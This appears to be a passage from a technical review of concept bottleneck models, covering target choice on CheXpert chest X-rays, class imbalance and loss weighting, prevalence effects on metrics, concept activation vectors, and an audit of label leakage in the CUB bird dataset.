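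The defence works for concept prediction, but concept scores measure that directly, so no target is needed. Correct predictions of the target can also hide concept errors. The 29 points include the X-rays on which the model was right but the report label was wrong.

Fenoglio and colleagues also use a measure that avoids part of the circularity. After each correction, they score every variable the model still predicts, including the remaining concepts. This measure is more informative for models that link concepts, because correcting one concept in an ordinary bottleneck model doesn't change its predictions for the others.

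### Three groups of findings as the target

*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* drops "No Finding" because so few X-rays have it. Graph CBM, the model in the paper, learns a network of connections between concepts, so that a change in one score spreads to related ones. For CheXpert, the target is one of three groups formed from 11 observations:

- heart and central chest: Enlarged Cardiomediastinum, Cardiomegaly, Edema
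- lung tissue: Lung Opacity, Lung Lesion, Consolidation, Pneumonia
- pleura and lung structure: Atelectasis, Pneumothorax, Pleural Effusion, Pleural Other

Fracture is left out because it has nothing in common with the others. Support Devices is not in any group either, and there is no group for normal X-rays.

For an X-ray with a single finding, the target can still be looked up in a list. Patients with findings in several groups are assigned the group of the "most significant" abnormality, but the paper gives no rule for deciding which one that is. If the researchers applied a fixed order of priority, the target is still a function of the concepts. Otherwise, two X-rays with the same findings can have different targets, and some errors are unavoidable for any model.

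Such overlaps must be common, because abnormal reports have about two positive pathologies on average and the groups don't follow the hierarchy of observations that Jain and colleagues described. Edema and atelectasis are both kinds of lung opacity, but here edema is in the heart group and atelectasis is in the pleural group. A fully labelled X-ray with edema is also labelled with lung opacity, so it falls into two groups.

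Three models predicted this target about equally well. Over ten runs, the ordinary bottleneck model averaged 66.4% accuracy and Graph CBM 66.8%, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary model's runs (0.86 points). The concept embedding model scored 66.7%, but it predicted the concepts less well than the ordinary bottleneck model, with an AUROC of 77.9% against 83.4%.

### Leaving out "Lung Opacity"

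Another way to weaken the link between the concepts and the prediction target is to remove the concept that reveals the most about the target. Lung Opacity is positive in 54% of the abnormal reports that Smit and colleagues counted, and it includes several narrower findings. Telling a model that an opacity is present amounts to telling it that the X-ray is abnormal.

If "No Finding" remains the target, leaving this concept out makes the concept set incomplete. A report that mentions only an opacity now has zeros for all twelve remaining pathology and device labels, just like a normal report, but its target is abnormal. This can be useful for testing a concept embedding model, which is meant to cope with missing information, but an ordinary bottleneck model will lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to its image network.

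VisualCheXbert labels each of eight observations yes or no, so there are no uncertain or blank labels to convert. Removing Lung Opacity and using "No Finding" as the target leaves six concepts: Support Devices, Pleural Effusion, Edema, Atelectasis, Cardiomegaly and Enlarged Cardiomediastinum. VisualCheXbert predicts "No Finding" with a separate regression, so the target is no longer derived from the other labels by a rule and can contradict them.

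This doesn't make the target independent, since each VisualCheXbert label partly reflects the report's other findings. An f may therefore do well because it has learned how VisualCheXbert's labels are correlated, or badly because it fails to reproduce VisualCheXbert's errors.

### Finer findings from radiologists' phrases

A more thorough solution is to choose concepts that are evidence for a diagnosis rather than other diagnoses. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) did this for MIMIC-CXR with the XpertXAI model in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. A radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the phrases that doctors use for six targets. Software then searched the Findings and Impression sections of each report for those phrases, skipping negated ones. The radiologist grouped the phrases into 17 concepts.

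| Target | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Healthy | unremarkable |
| Lung cancer | mass, nodule, irregular hilum (the root of the lung), adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes), irregular parenchyma (lung tissue) |
| Pneumonia | pneumonitis, consolidation, infection, opacities |
| Pleural effusion | effusion, fluid, costophrenic angle (the corner between ribs and diaphragm), meniscus sign (a curved upper edge of fluid) |
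| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart |
| Pneumothorax | absent lung markings, irregular diaphragm |

The targets are CheXpert-style labels, with "Lung Lesion" standing in for lung cancer and "No Finding" for healthy. After reducing the surplus of healthy cases, the researchers had 35,893 pairs, each made up of a report and an X-ray taken from back to front. They trained the two parts of the model independently and tried three kinds of classifier for the second part. For the target, a decision tree, which classifies through a series of yes-or-no questions, scored an F1 of 0.866, a support vector machine 0.782 and a small neural network 0.688. An ordinary image network without concepts scored 0.740.

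The ordinary network's reported F1 is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731). This is impossible if all three are averaged over the classes in the same way, so the F1 column was probably averaged differently. The ranking of the models may well be unaffected, but the F1 values are hard to compare with those in other papers.

For the concepts, XpertXAI scored 0.842, against 0.799 for XCBs, a bottleneck model that finds its own concepts in the reports. Rafferty and colleagues counted an XpertXAI prediction as successful if the concept in the report was among the model's two highest-scoring ones, but for XCBs they used the top five. Using more concepts makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also lets in more wrong ones, so part of the difference in precision (0.772 against 0.588) may come from this choice.

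One radiologist also rated the explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 labelled as cancer and 20 as healthy. The radiologist judged XpertXAI's explanations fully relevant for all the healthy X-rays and most of the cancer ones, and objected only that it sometimes confused masses with nodules. This is better evidence than a match with the report, because a person looked at the image, but it covers only two of the six targets.

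The finer concepts reduce the logical dependence between concept and target more for some targets than for others. A doctor can infer a pneumothorax from absent lung markings, and an effusion from the meniscus sign, both of which are visible on the X-ray. But "effusion" is also a concept for pleural effusion, and the only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which means the same thing. In these cases, one program extracts the concept and another extracts the target from the same sentence of the same report, so a high score for f mainly shows that the programs' outputs agree.

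Rafferty and colleagues argue that their extraction is better than CheXpert's because it accounts for negation. The CheXpert labeler also does this, so any advantage must come from the phrase list or the additional section of the report. Their 2026 causal model, XpertCausal, relies on the same kind of extraction.

The concepts explain more about lung cancer than about any other target, but lung cancer also has the weakest label. "Lung Lesion" covers any reported nodule or mass, including harmless ones, so the concept "nodule" nearly defines the label but is a much weaker indicator of cancer. Testing the step from nodule to cancer would require a target from outside the report, such as a biopsy result.

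## Balancing rare and common concepts

The rarest of the 112 bird concepts left after the ten-species threshold have a prevalence of about 5%, so a model that answers "absent" for every photograph is about 95% accurate on them. A CUB image has about 32 of the original 312 attributes, so the same answer is correct for about 90% of all labels. For the 13 CheXpert findings, it is correct for 82% of labels, based on Smit and colleagues' counts, if uncertain and blank labels count as absent. Answering "present" for Support Devices, which are marked present in more than half of the reports, raises accuracy to 83%.

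The baseline, the accuracy of always answering "absent", has to be calculated from the labels a study scores. Koh and colleagues give a ratio of one "present" label to nine "absent" ones, which fits the full list of 312 concepts better than the 112 they kept. Their bottleneck models reach 97% accuracy and an F1 of 0.92 on concepts. If that F1 pools all concepts, the two figures are consistent only when true positives make up about 17% of the labels. Always answering "absent" would then score roughly 80% on the 112 concepts.

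A useful model can also have lower accuracy than the baseline. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that looks for signs of pain in sheep's faces. Its concept accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 86.9% for a baseline that always names the usual state of each facial region. But the model's recall, averaged over the states, was higher, at 0.563 compared with 0.429, because the baseline never detects a sign of pain. The paper recommends reporting each concept's recall with its base rate and number of examples.

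A rare target causes the same problem during interventions. Skirzyński and colleagues compared several architectures on such a target, correcting concepts perfectly. They marked the accuracy of always predicting the common class as a baseline. The ordinary bottleneck model and the concept embedding model made more correct predictions as concepts were corrected. A probabilistic variant stayed near the baseline until every concept had been corrected, which would have been hard to notice if the baseline had not been marked.

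### Weighting the loss

The usual remedy in training is to make mistakes on "present" labels cost more. PyTorch Concepts has a function that computes a weight for each bird concept from the number of images N and the number of positives $n_{pos}$:

$$w = \frac{N}{n_{pos}} - 1.$$

This is the number of "absent" labels for each "present" one. A concept found in 10 of 200 equally common species has N/n_pos = 20, so w = 19. The 10 species then weigh as much in total as the other 190. With q for the concept score and c for the label, the weighted loss is

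$$L = -\big[\,w\,c \ln q + (1-c)\ln(1-q)\,\big].$$

*DF-CBM* (2026), a bottleneck model for detecting faked images of faces, uses the same ratio but gives less weight to "absent" labels on fake images, since the annotators may have overlooked a flaw. A similar discount might suit CheXpert's blanks, which are weaker evidence of absence than a radiologist's denial. *MCM* (2025) recalculates its weights for every training batch, in inverse proportion to a concept's frequency in that batch. It adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when a batch contains no positive examples, which would happen in about one in 27 batches of 64 images at 5% prevalence.

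On CheXpert, the weight depends heavily on how uncertain labels are handled. By Smit and colleagues' counts, pneumonia gets a weight of 40 if uncertain labels count as absent and 8 if they count as present. Support Devices gets 0.8, so a missed device is penalized slightly less than a false alarm.

Weighting changes what a score means. Take images that look alike and of which a share π truly have the concept. Their average loss is $-w\pi \ln q - (1-\pi)\ln(1-q)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the score that minimises it:

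$$q = \frac{w\pi}{w\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

| True chance π | Best score without weights | Best score with w = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A weighted model therefore marks the concept as present whenever its chance exceeds 5%, the concept's prevalence. This raises recall and lowers precision. The scores are no longer calibrated, so the concept is present in far fewer than half of the images scored at 0.5. In this ideal case, the order of the images stays the same, so AUROC does too, and anyone who knows $w$ can recover the true chance as $\pi = q/(q + w(1-q))$.

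In a bottleneck model, f receives the inflated scores as inputs. Suppose a bird lacks 50 rare concepts, each with a true chance of 1%. Without weights, their scores add up to 0.5. With w = 19, they add up to about 8, as if the bird had eight of them. Sequential and joint training let f adjust to the inflation, but an independently trained f was trained only on zeros and ones. Inflated scores could also distort a policy like Chauhan and colleagues', which prioritizes asking about concepts with uncertain predictions. With w = 19, a score of 0.5 suggests complete uncertainty, but the concept is absent 19 times out of 20.

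### How prevalence enters the metric

Let p be the prevalence, t the true-positive rate (another name for recall) and f, in this part only, the false-positive rate, the share of absent cases that the model marks present. Among N images, pN have the concept and the model finds tpN of them. It also wrongly marks f(1−p)N of the others. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

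The table applies this to a detector with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The last two columns give the best score a constant answer can get. For precision and F1, that answer is "present".

| Metric | Detector, p = 0.5 | Detector, p = 0.05 | Constant, p = 0.5 | Constant, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
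| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

The detector distinguishes present from absent equally well in both cases. But at 5% prevalence, seven of its ten "present" answers are wrong, because there are so many more images without the concept that false positives outnumber true positives.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of absent cases that the model gets right, (t + 1 − f)/2. It doesn't contain p, so it hides the false alarms that a user would meet. F1 does contain p, and so does its baseline. Always answering "present" has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is

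$$\frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The detector's F1 of 0.43 on the rare concept is 0.33 above the baseline of labeling every example positive, while its F1 of 0.84 on the common concept is only 0.17 above it. An F1 of 0.6 would be respectable at 5% prevalence but below the baseline at 50%.

Average precision, like AUROC, needs no threshold. With the images ranked from highest score to lowest, it is the mean of the precision values at each image that has the concept. In the earlier example of ten photographs, the four with a yellow breast ranked first, third, fourth and sixth, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/6)/4 = 0.77. If every photograph without a yellow breast is replaced by ten copies of itself, prevalence drops from 40% to 6% and average precision falls to 0.39. AUROC stays at 0.83, because each photograph with a yellow breast still outranks the same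 share of those without one.

Results on real X-rays show a similar gap. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) trained a standard image network on two collections. On five CheXpert findings, the network had an AUROC of 0.886 and an area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC, nearly the same as average precision) of 0.657. On a collection with 40 findings, many of them rare, AUROC was 0.761 and AUPRC was 0.170. The second task may also be harder, so prevalence may not explain the whole drop.

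When a benchmark has many concepts, the averaging method also affects the score. If a model has the t and f above on one concept at 50% prevalence and another at 5%, the mean of the two F1 scores is 0.64. Pooling all the labels first gives 0.78, since most of the positives belong to the common concept. Averaging per concept makes failures on rare concepts easier to see, but it gives their noisy scores the same weight as the more reliable scores on common ones. If a test set has only four X-rays with a finding, one more correct detection raises recall by 25 percentage points.

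None of these averages separates the subgroups within a concept. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) found that balanced accuracy and F1 still mostly reflect performance on the largest subgroups within the rare class, though the evidence was weaker for AUROC. If most yellow-breasted birds in a test set are warblers, a detector could miss yellow-breasted flycatchers and still score well on "yellow breast".

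### Equal samples for concept vectors

Researchers can also balance the images, often by computing a concept activation vector from equal numbers of images with and without the concept. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) used 250 X-rays labelled with a finding and 250 without it. They drew samples from both CheXpert and NIH, another large collection of chest X-rays with labels extracted from reports. They took the activations from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images.

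To see how stable the vectors were, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For atelectasis, the averages were:

| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two NIH samples | 0.27 |
| Two CheXpert samples | 0.22 |
| An NIH sample and a CheXpert sample | 0.10 |
| The NIH average and the CheXpert average | 0.41 |
| A CheXpert sample and a random vector | 0.00 |

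The first two values are probably too high. Their standard deviations, 0.24 and 0.26, are larger than the spread of 0.08 for comparisons between the datasets. Ten vectors per dataset would produce almost exactly these means and deviations if the calculation included comparing each vector with itself, which always gives 1. Without these self-comparisons, the mean similarity would be about 0.18 within NIH and 0.13 within CheXpert. Vectors from two equally balanced CheXpert samples would then be only slightly more similar than vectors from different datasets.

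Maksudov and colleagues consider even 0.10 high for a space with so many dimensions, and random vectors stay much closer to zero. The vectors evidently share some signal, but each is mostly specific to its sample. The researchers used the vectors to exaggerate or reduce a finding in an image, then compared the changed area with the area marked for the finding. For cardiomegaly, averaging several vectors raised the overlap, as a share of the combined area, from 0.14 to 0.22 for CheXpert and from 0.26 to 0.36 for NIH. An older method, which follows a classifier's gradient, reached 0.29. For atelectasis, averaged vectors reached at most 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the older method.

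Equal numbers make sense when labelled images are scarce. Suppose the vector is simply the difference between the mean activations of n positive and N negative images, with the same spread σ² in both groups. Its variance is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

With 500 images in total, the variance is smallest, at 0.008σ², when there are 250 positives and 250 negatives. A split of 50 and 450 raises it to 0.022σ². But if more negatives are readily available, keeping the 250 positives and increasing the negatives to 2,500 lowers the variance to 0.0044σ², so balancing the classes would discard useful images.

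Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved a similar result for logistic regression. If the concept images are fixed and the number of random images, N, grows, the variance due to the choice of random images falls in proportion to 1/N, however unequal the groups become. The classifier's intercept absorbs the imbalance while the direction converges. They found the same pattern in experiments on images, tables and text.

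The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, because when a concept barely affects an image's class score, a tiny change in the vector can switch that effect from a rise to a fall. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting as many random images as possible into one run to get a stable direction, for example to edit a model, but dividing them among several smaller runs and averaging the scores to get a stable TCAV score.

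### What counts as a negative example

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, compute the vector without training a classifier. They take the mean activation of all the images and draw the vector from there to the mean of the concept images. Their derivation assumes equal numbers, but the direction doesn't depend on this. If concept images make up a share a of the total, and $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the means of the concept images and the random ones, the vector is

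$$\mu_c - \big[a\mu_c + (1-a)\mu_r\big] = (1-a)(\mu_c - \mu_r),$$

which points the same way for any a below 1. The boundary between "present" and "absent" does move, because it passes through the overall mean. With equal numbers, that lies halfway between the two groups. With one concept image for every nine random ones, it lies only a tenth of the way from the random images to the concept images, so almost half of the random images could fall on the "present" side.

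Schmalwasser and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on MIMIC-CXR, using the CheXpert labeler to find X-rays with 16 detailed concepts, such as pleural fluid. They first used random X-rays as negatives, then replaced them with X-rays that the labeler had explicitly marked as negative. Accuracy fell for this method and for two established ways of computing the vectors, although they had expected cleaner negatives to help. They suspect a problem with how the negative examples were sampled.

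One possible reason is that radiologists tend to report that a finding is absent when they had reason to look for it. A patient whose report rules out pleural fluid may look more like a patient who has it than a random patient does. The lower accuracy would then reflect a harder test, and the vectors might even be better. Scoring both kinds of vector on the same test images would show which kind is better.

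Imbalance can also affect methods that learn concepts without labels. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested their method, which clusters activations, on computer-generated CLEVR images of single objects in three colours and three shapes. On the full set of about 1,000 images, the learned concepts matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The true "red" here is the mean activation of all red objects. The more red objects they removed from the training images, the further the learned "red" moved from the true one.

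The theory assumes that every combination of colour and shape is about equally common, so that "sphere" is the plain average of red, green and blue spheres. Removing 90% of the red objects would reduce red spheres from a third of all spheres to about a twentieth. The average for "sphere" would then lean towards green and blue, even though the definition of a sphere had not changed. The experiment covers one colour in one artificial dataset, so it shows the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size in photographs. A researcher could undo the imbalance by reweighting the images, but this requires labels, which methods that discover concepts don't have.

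### Balancing one label shifts the others

Balancing the target label also changes how common each concept is. Only 8.8% of the CheXpert reports that Smit and colleagues counted have a positive "No Finding" label. Fenoglio and colleagues balance normal and abnormal X-rays, which means using far fewer abnormal ones than the dataset contains. If the abnormal X-rays are chosen at random, every pathology becomes rarer. When only positive labels are counted, pleural effusion falls from 40% to 22% and pneumonia from 2.4% to 1.3%. The loss weight for pneumonia rises from 40 to 74. CUB's target needs no balancing because most species have 60 photographs, but some of its concepts are still much more common than others.

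Rafferty and colleagues (2026) had too many normal X-rays in their MIMIC-CXR data and removed some with One-Sided Selection, which drops examples of the common class that are redundant or very close to another class. They did this before splitting the data, so the test set may also have lost some of its most difficult normal X-rays. Their causal model had a calibration error of 0.008 on the diagnoses, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary image network, but these errors were also measured on the altered mix. If a selection keeps half of the normal X-rays, a predicted 50% chance of disease corresponds to 33% in the original data.

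Findings that occur together cause another problem. For example, doctors treat many cases of pneumothorax with a chest tube, which drains the air. The counts below are invented.

| | All 10,000 X-rays | With a chest tube | Balanced 2,000 | With a chest tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| No pneumothorax | 9,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,050 (10.5%) | 2,000 | 650 (32.5%) |

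Balancing pneumothorax has tripled the prevalence of chest tubes but has not separated the two concepts. A model that relies only on the tube, labelling every X-ray with one as pneumothorax, has a precision of 57% on the full set and 92% on the balanced set. Its balanced accuracy is 77.5% on both.

To remove the shortcut, a researcher would need equal numbers of X-rays for all four combinations of pneumothorax and chest tube, present or absent. The smallest group, pneumothorax without a tube, has 400 X-rays, so the balanced set shrinks to 1,600 X-rays, and the accuracy of the model that recognises only tubes falls to 50%. This works for two findings, but thirteen yes-or-no findings have 8,192 combinations, many of them rare or medically impossible. CheXpert also uses a single label for all support devices, so even the four-way split would need new annotation to identify chest tubes.

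### CheXpert 5x200

CheXpert 5x200, the best-known balanced version of CheXpert, has 200 X-rays for each of five findings, and every X-ray is positive for only one finding. *GLoRIA* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to test a model that matches X-rays with text. The test looks for the single best match, and an X-ray showing both edema and an effusion would have two correct descriptions.

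The rule came from an earlier set of eight categories in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020), which calls it "exclusive positivity". The list in *GLoRIA* omits consolidation and splits pleural effusion into two items. *Eye-gaze Guided Multi-modal Alignment for Medical Representation Learning* (2024) correctly lists the five categories as atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion.

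Each X-ray in the set has exactly one finding, so none are normal, and each finding has a prevalence of 20%. This selection is unusual because abnormal reports in CheXpert have about two positive pathologies on average. It also reverses a medical association. Heart failure often causes edema and effusions together, but in this set, a model that recognises edema can rule out an effusion.

Equal classes make chance easy to calculate: with five, guessing is right 20% of the time. *MedCLIP* (2022) tested two models on retrieving matching sentences for these X-rays, and only 19% to 21% of their results were correct, no better than guessing. One of the models, ConVIRT, had reached 67% for the top five results in Huang and colleagues' test. The two tests used the same balanced set of images, but their results aren't comparable because Huang and colleagues used CheXpert's reports, *MedCLIP* had to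 take sentences from MIMIC-CXR, and each team had its own version of the model.

*Beyond Explanation*, from October 2026, uses 5x200 to compare an existing X-ray classifier with a bottleneck model built on it, before and after fine-tuning with concept interventions. It calls the set "multi-label", although each X-ray was chosen to have one label. Macro-averaged F1 (the plain mean over the findings) was 0.40 for the original classifier, 0.59 for the bottleneck model and 0.61 after fine-tuning. Each finding is present in 20% of the X-rays, so always answering "present" gives an F1 of 0.33. The original classifier was only 0.07 above this baseline overall, and below it on edema (0.28) and consolidation (0.09).

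Consolidation also shows why a gain in F1 should be checked against a second metric. Before fine-tuning, the bottleneck model raised F1 from 0.09 to 0.51, but AUROC went from 0.71 to 0.69, so it was no better at ranking X-rays by likelihood of consolidation. The original classifier found only 5% of the cases at its threshold, while the bottleneck model found 71%, so most of the F1 gain probably came from where the threshold fell among each model's scores.

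The precision formula gives a rough estimate of how the fine-tuned model's results would change at CheXpert's own prevalence. The share of reports counts only positive labels, and the last column assumes that t and f stay the same.

| Finding | Share of CheXpert reports | Precision on 5x200 | Precision at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 40% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Edema | 26% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
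| Atelectasis | 16% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cardiomegaly | 12% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Consolidation | 7% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Effusion and cardiomegaly have the same precision on the balanced set but differ by 28 points here. The calculation's assumption is generous, since real X-rays include normal ones, which are easier to distinguish from effusion than X-rays with edema are. AUROC would also change, because it depends on which kinds of X-rays lack the finding, though not on how many there are.

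### Which balance for which question

A balanced set is useful for comparing how well models separate present from absent concepts, and it requires fewer images to estimate recall on a rare concept reliably. It can't directly show how often a "present" prediction will be correct in a doctor's practice. Estimating that requires either test images with the same prevalence as the place where the model will be used or a correction using the formula above.

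| Question | Images or training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model separate present from absent? | Balanced or natural test set, with the same kinds of negatives for every model | AUROC or balanced accuracy, for each concept |
| How often is a "present" right in use? | Natural prevalence | Precision or average precision, beside the prevalence |
| Can someone read the score as a probability? | No loss weights, or a correction for them | Calibration error at natural prevalence |
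| Does the model find rare concepts at all? | Loss weights, or extra positives in training | Recall and false-positive rate, with the number of positives |
| Does it rely on a finding that occurs alongside? | Equal numbers of all combinations of the two | Recall and false-positive rate, with and without the other finding |
| Which direction represents the concept? | Equal groups if labels are scarce, otherwise more negatives | Cosine similarity between vectors from separate samples |

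## What concept accuracy measures when a species shares one label set

On the standard version of CUB, a model could predict every concept correctly without detecting any of them. The majority vote gives all photographs of a species the same 112 labels, and each species has its own combination, so a network that recognises the species can infer the labels. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where the accuracy of bottleneck models on CUB comes from. Their results are relevant to an older dispute about leakage. Many researchers want to eliminate it, but at least one considers it necessary.

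### Looking the concepts up

The shortcut takes two steps. A classifier h names the species in the photograph, and a table T with one row of labels per species supplies the concepts:

$$\hat{c} = T[h(x)].$$

If h recognises a goldfinch from its head, the table gives the label "yellow breast" even when the bird has its back to the camera. This label counts as correct because the test labels come from the same table.

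When h predicts the wrong species, only the labels that differ between the two species are wrong. The concept error is therefore e × d, where e is the species error and d is the average share of labels that differ between the true species and the one wrongly predicted. The ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained without concept labels had a species error of 17.5%. If the species it confused differed in 20 of the 112 labels on average, adding a table of each species' labels would give it a concept error of 3.1%, the same as that of their joint bottleneck model.

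Training on class-level labels favours bottleneck models that behave as if they identified the species and looked up its attributes in a table, though no such model contains one. When a wing is hidden, or a female lacks the male's black wings, the species' general appearance predicts the wing-colour label better than the wing does.

### Where the two sets of labels disagree

Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the workers' labels for the same 112 concepts and found that the two sets agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers rated "definitely", about 55% of the pairs, raises agreement to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the mismatch.

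Hidden parts do not explain most of the disagreements between workers' labels and species labels, although agreement is lower for attributes that are often out of view, such as tail shape. A hidden part would usually make the worker's label "absent" and the species' label "present". In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present and the species vote marked it absent. This happens when a bird differs from most of its species, or when workers divide their answers among similar options such as brown and buff.

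The vote removes a large share of the workers' "present" marks. Suppose a fifth of the class-level labels are "present", as estimated earlier from the F1 of Koh and colleagues' models. The 18% of pairs on which the worker and the vote disagree would then consist of about 11.5% that only the worker marked present and 6.5% that only the vote did. Workers would have marked 25% of all pairs present, and the vote would have removed nearly half of those marks. In about a third of the vote's "present" labels, the worker who looked at the photograph would not have marked the attribute present. Cohen's kappa between the two label sets would be about 0.49.

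The audit treats 82% as the score a perfect observer of each photograph would get on the class-level labels, so that anything well above it must come from species cues. This assumes that the workers were right. Where the vote corrected a worker's mistake, a model that uses the right part of the bird can match the vote and score higher. But to reach 94.9%, the concept embedding model (CEM) in the audit had to match the vote in at least 72% of the pairs where the worker and the vote disagreed. The vote is unlikely to have been right about the photograph that often, given how it treats hidden parts and unusual plumages.

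The same CEM scored only 81.2% against the workers' labels, while always answering "absent" would score about 75% by the estimate above. Saralajew and colleagues still take scores like this one as a sign that the two label sets are broadly consistent.

### Naming the species from the workers' labels

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the concepts predict the species without majority voting. They trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' 112 labels for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best one, a small neural network, named the right species for 37.5% of the test birds, whereas widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. Masking the concepts rated "not visible" did not change the 37.5% figure, but masking everything rated below "definitely" lowered accuracy considerably.

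The gap does not prove that those models use information other than the concepts, because the concepts can support a species accuracy above 37.5%. Each label comes from one worker, and wrong labels cause the species classifier to make more mistakes. A network trained on noisy labels can become more accurate than the labels, as Irvin and colleagues' X-ray classifier did on some findings, so a faithful concept detector might support a higher species accuracy than the workers' answers do. The labels also leave out shades. A worker has to choose whether a greyish-brown wing counts as brown, while a model can accurately describe it with a score of 0.6 for "brown wing". A third reason, which the audit does not discuss, is that the classifiers had only about 24 training examples per species.

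Saralajew and colleagues therefore call the figure the centre of a "reference band", but they never say how wide the band is, and they later place both 25% and 43% inside it. Readers can use the band as a reason to ask where the other 30 or 40 points come from, but not as a pass-or-fail test for a model.

### Probing the scores

The extra information could reach the prediction in two ways. It could go around the concept scores, or it could be inside them. To tell these apart, Saralajew and colleagues trained joint CBMs and CEMs, froze them, and fitted linear probes to predict the species from different parts of each model. Let A be the species accuracy of the model itself or of a probe. They define three gaps:

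$$\Delta_{bypass} = A_{model} - A_{scores}$$

$$\Delta_{encoding} = A_{scores} - A_{rounded}$$

$$\Delta_{embedding} = A_{vectors} - A_{scores}$$

The bypass gap is the accuracy that a probe cannot recover from the concept scores. The encoding gap is the accuracy lost when each score is rounded to "present" or "absent". The embedding gap exists only for the CEM and measures what the CEM's vectors contain beyond its scores. All values are percentages or percentage points, averaged over three runs.

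| Labels | Model | Model itself | Scores | Rounded | Vectors | Bypass | Encoding | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Class-level | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Instance-level | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Instance-level | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |

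The probe on the vectors comes close to or slightly exceeds the CEM's own accuracy, so the probing method can find the information. With instance-level labels, a person who saw all of the CEM's concept scores would still lack information that accounts for 15 points of species accuracy.

The CBM's bypass gap of 3.6 points can't come from a bypass, because its species classifier receives only the scores. Saralajew and colleagues point out that the classifier was trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards, and this difference alone could produce a gap. If so, the CBM's gap is a rough measure of the method's error. The CEM's 7.2-point gap under class-level labels is then only moderately convincing evidence of a bypass, but its 15.3-point gap under instance-level labels is far too large to explain this way.

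With class-level labels, rounding the scores to zero or one changes almost nothing. Rounding is a common remedy for leakage because it removes any information carried by the decimals, but each species has a unique set of correct zeros and ones, so the rounded scores still identify the species about 69% of the time.

Another check in the audit measures the lookup shortcut almost directly. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's 112 scores for each test photograph and found the species with the most similar official label set. That set differed from the rounded scores in only 3.9 labels on average, and it belonged to the right species 70.5% of the time. By comparison, the workers' labels for a photograph differ from its species' official set in about 20 of the 112 labels. The CEM's output therefore looks much more like some species' official label set than like a description of one bird.

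### Smaller patches, less information about the species

In the audit, Saralajew and colleagues changed one model step by step to see how species information gets into the concept scores. The main change was to the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence a single feature. A standard network such as ResNet50 can use most or all of the photograph for every concept, while BagNet calculates each feature from a small square patch. For each concept, the model then takes the highest score across all patches. They trained these versions on class-level concept labels only, then fitted a probe to predict species from the frozen scores.

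| Network | Patch | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Even the largest patch covers only about 2% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet-33 lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside the local patch.

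Some of that information was probably legitimate. Nobody can judge a bird's size or wing shape from a patch of 33 pixels, and the concepts' average AUROC also fell, from 92.9% to 83.2%. At nine pixels, concept accuracy is below the roughly 80% that a model would score by always answering "absent", so the 16% mainly shows that the concepts can no longer be detected. The networks may also differ in ways other than patch size, and the audit does not test every combination of settings. It therefore presents the sweep as evidence about the mechanism, not as an exact breakdown.

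They had suspected three other routes, and the evidence is clear for one of them, joint training. When they also trained BagNet-33 to predict the species, the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

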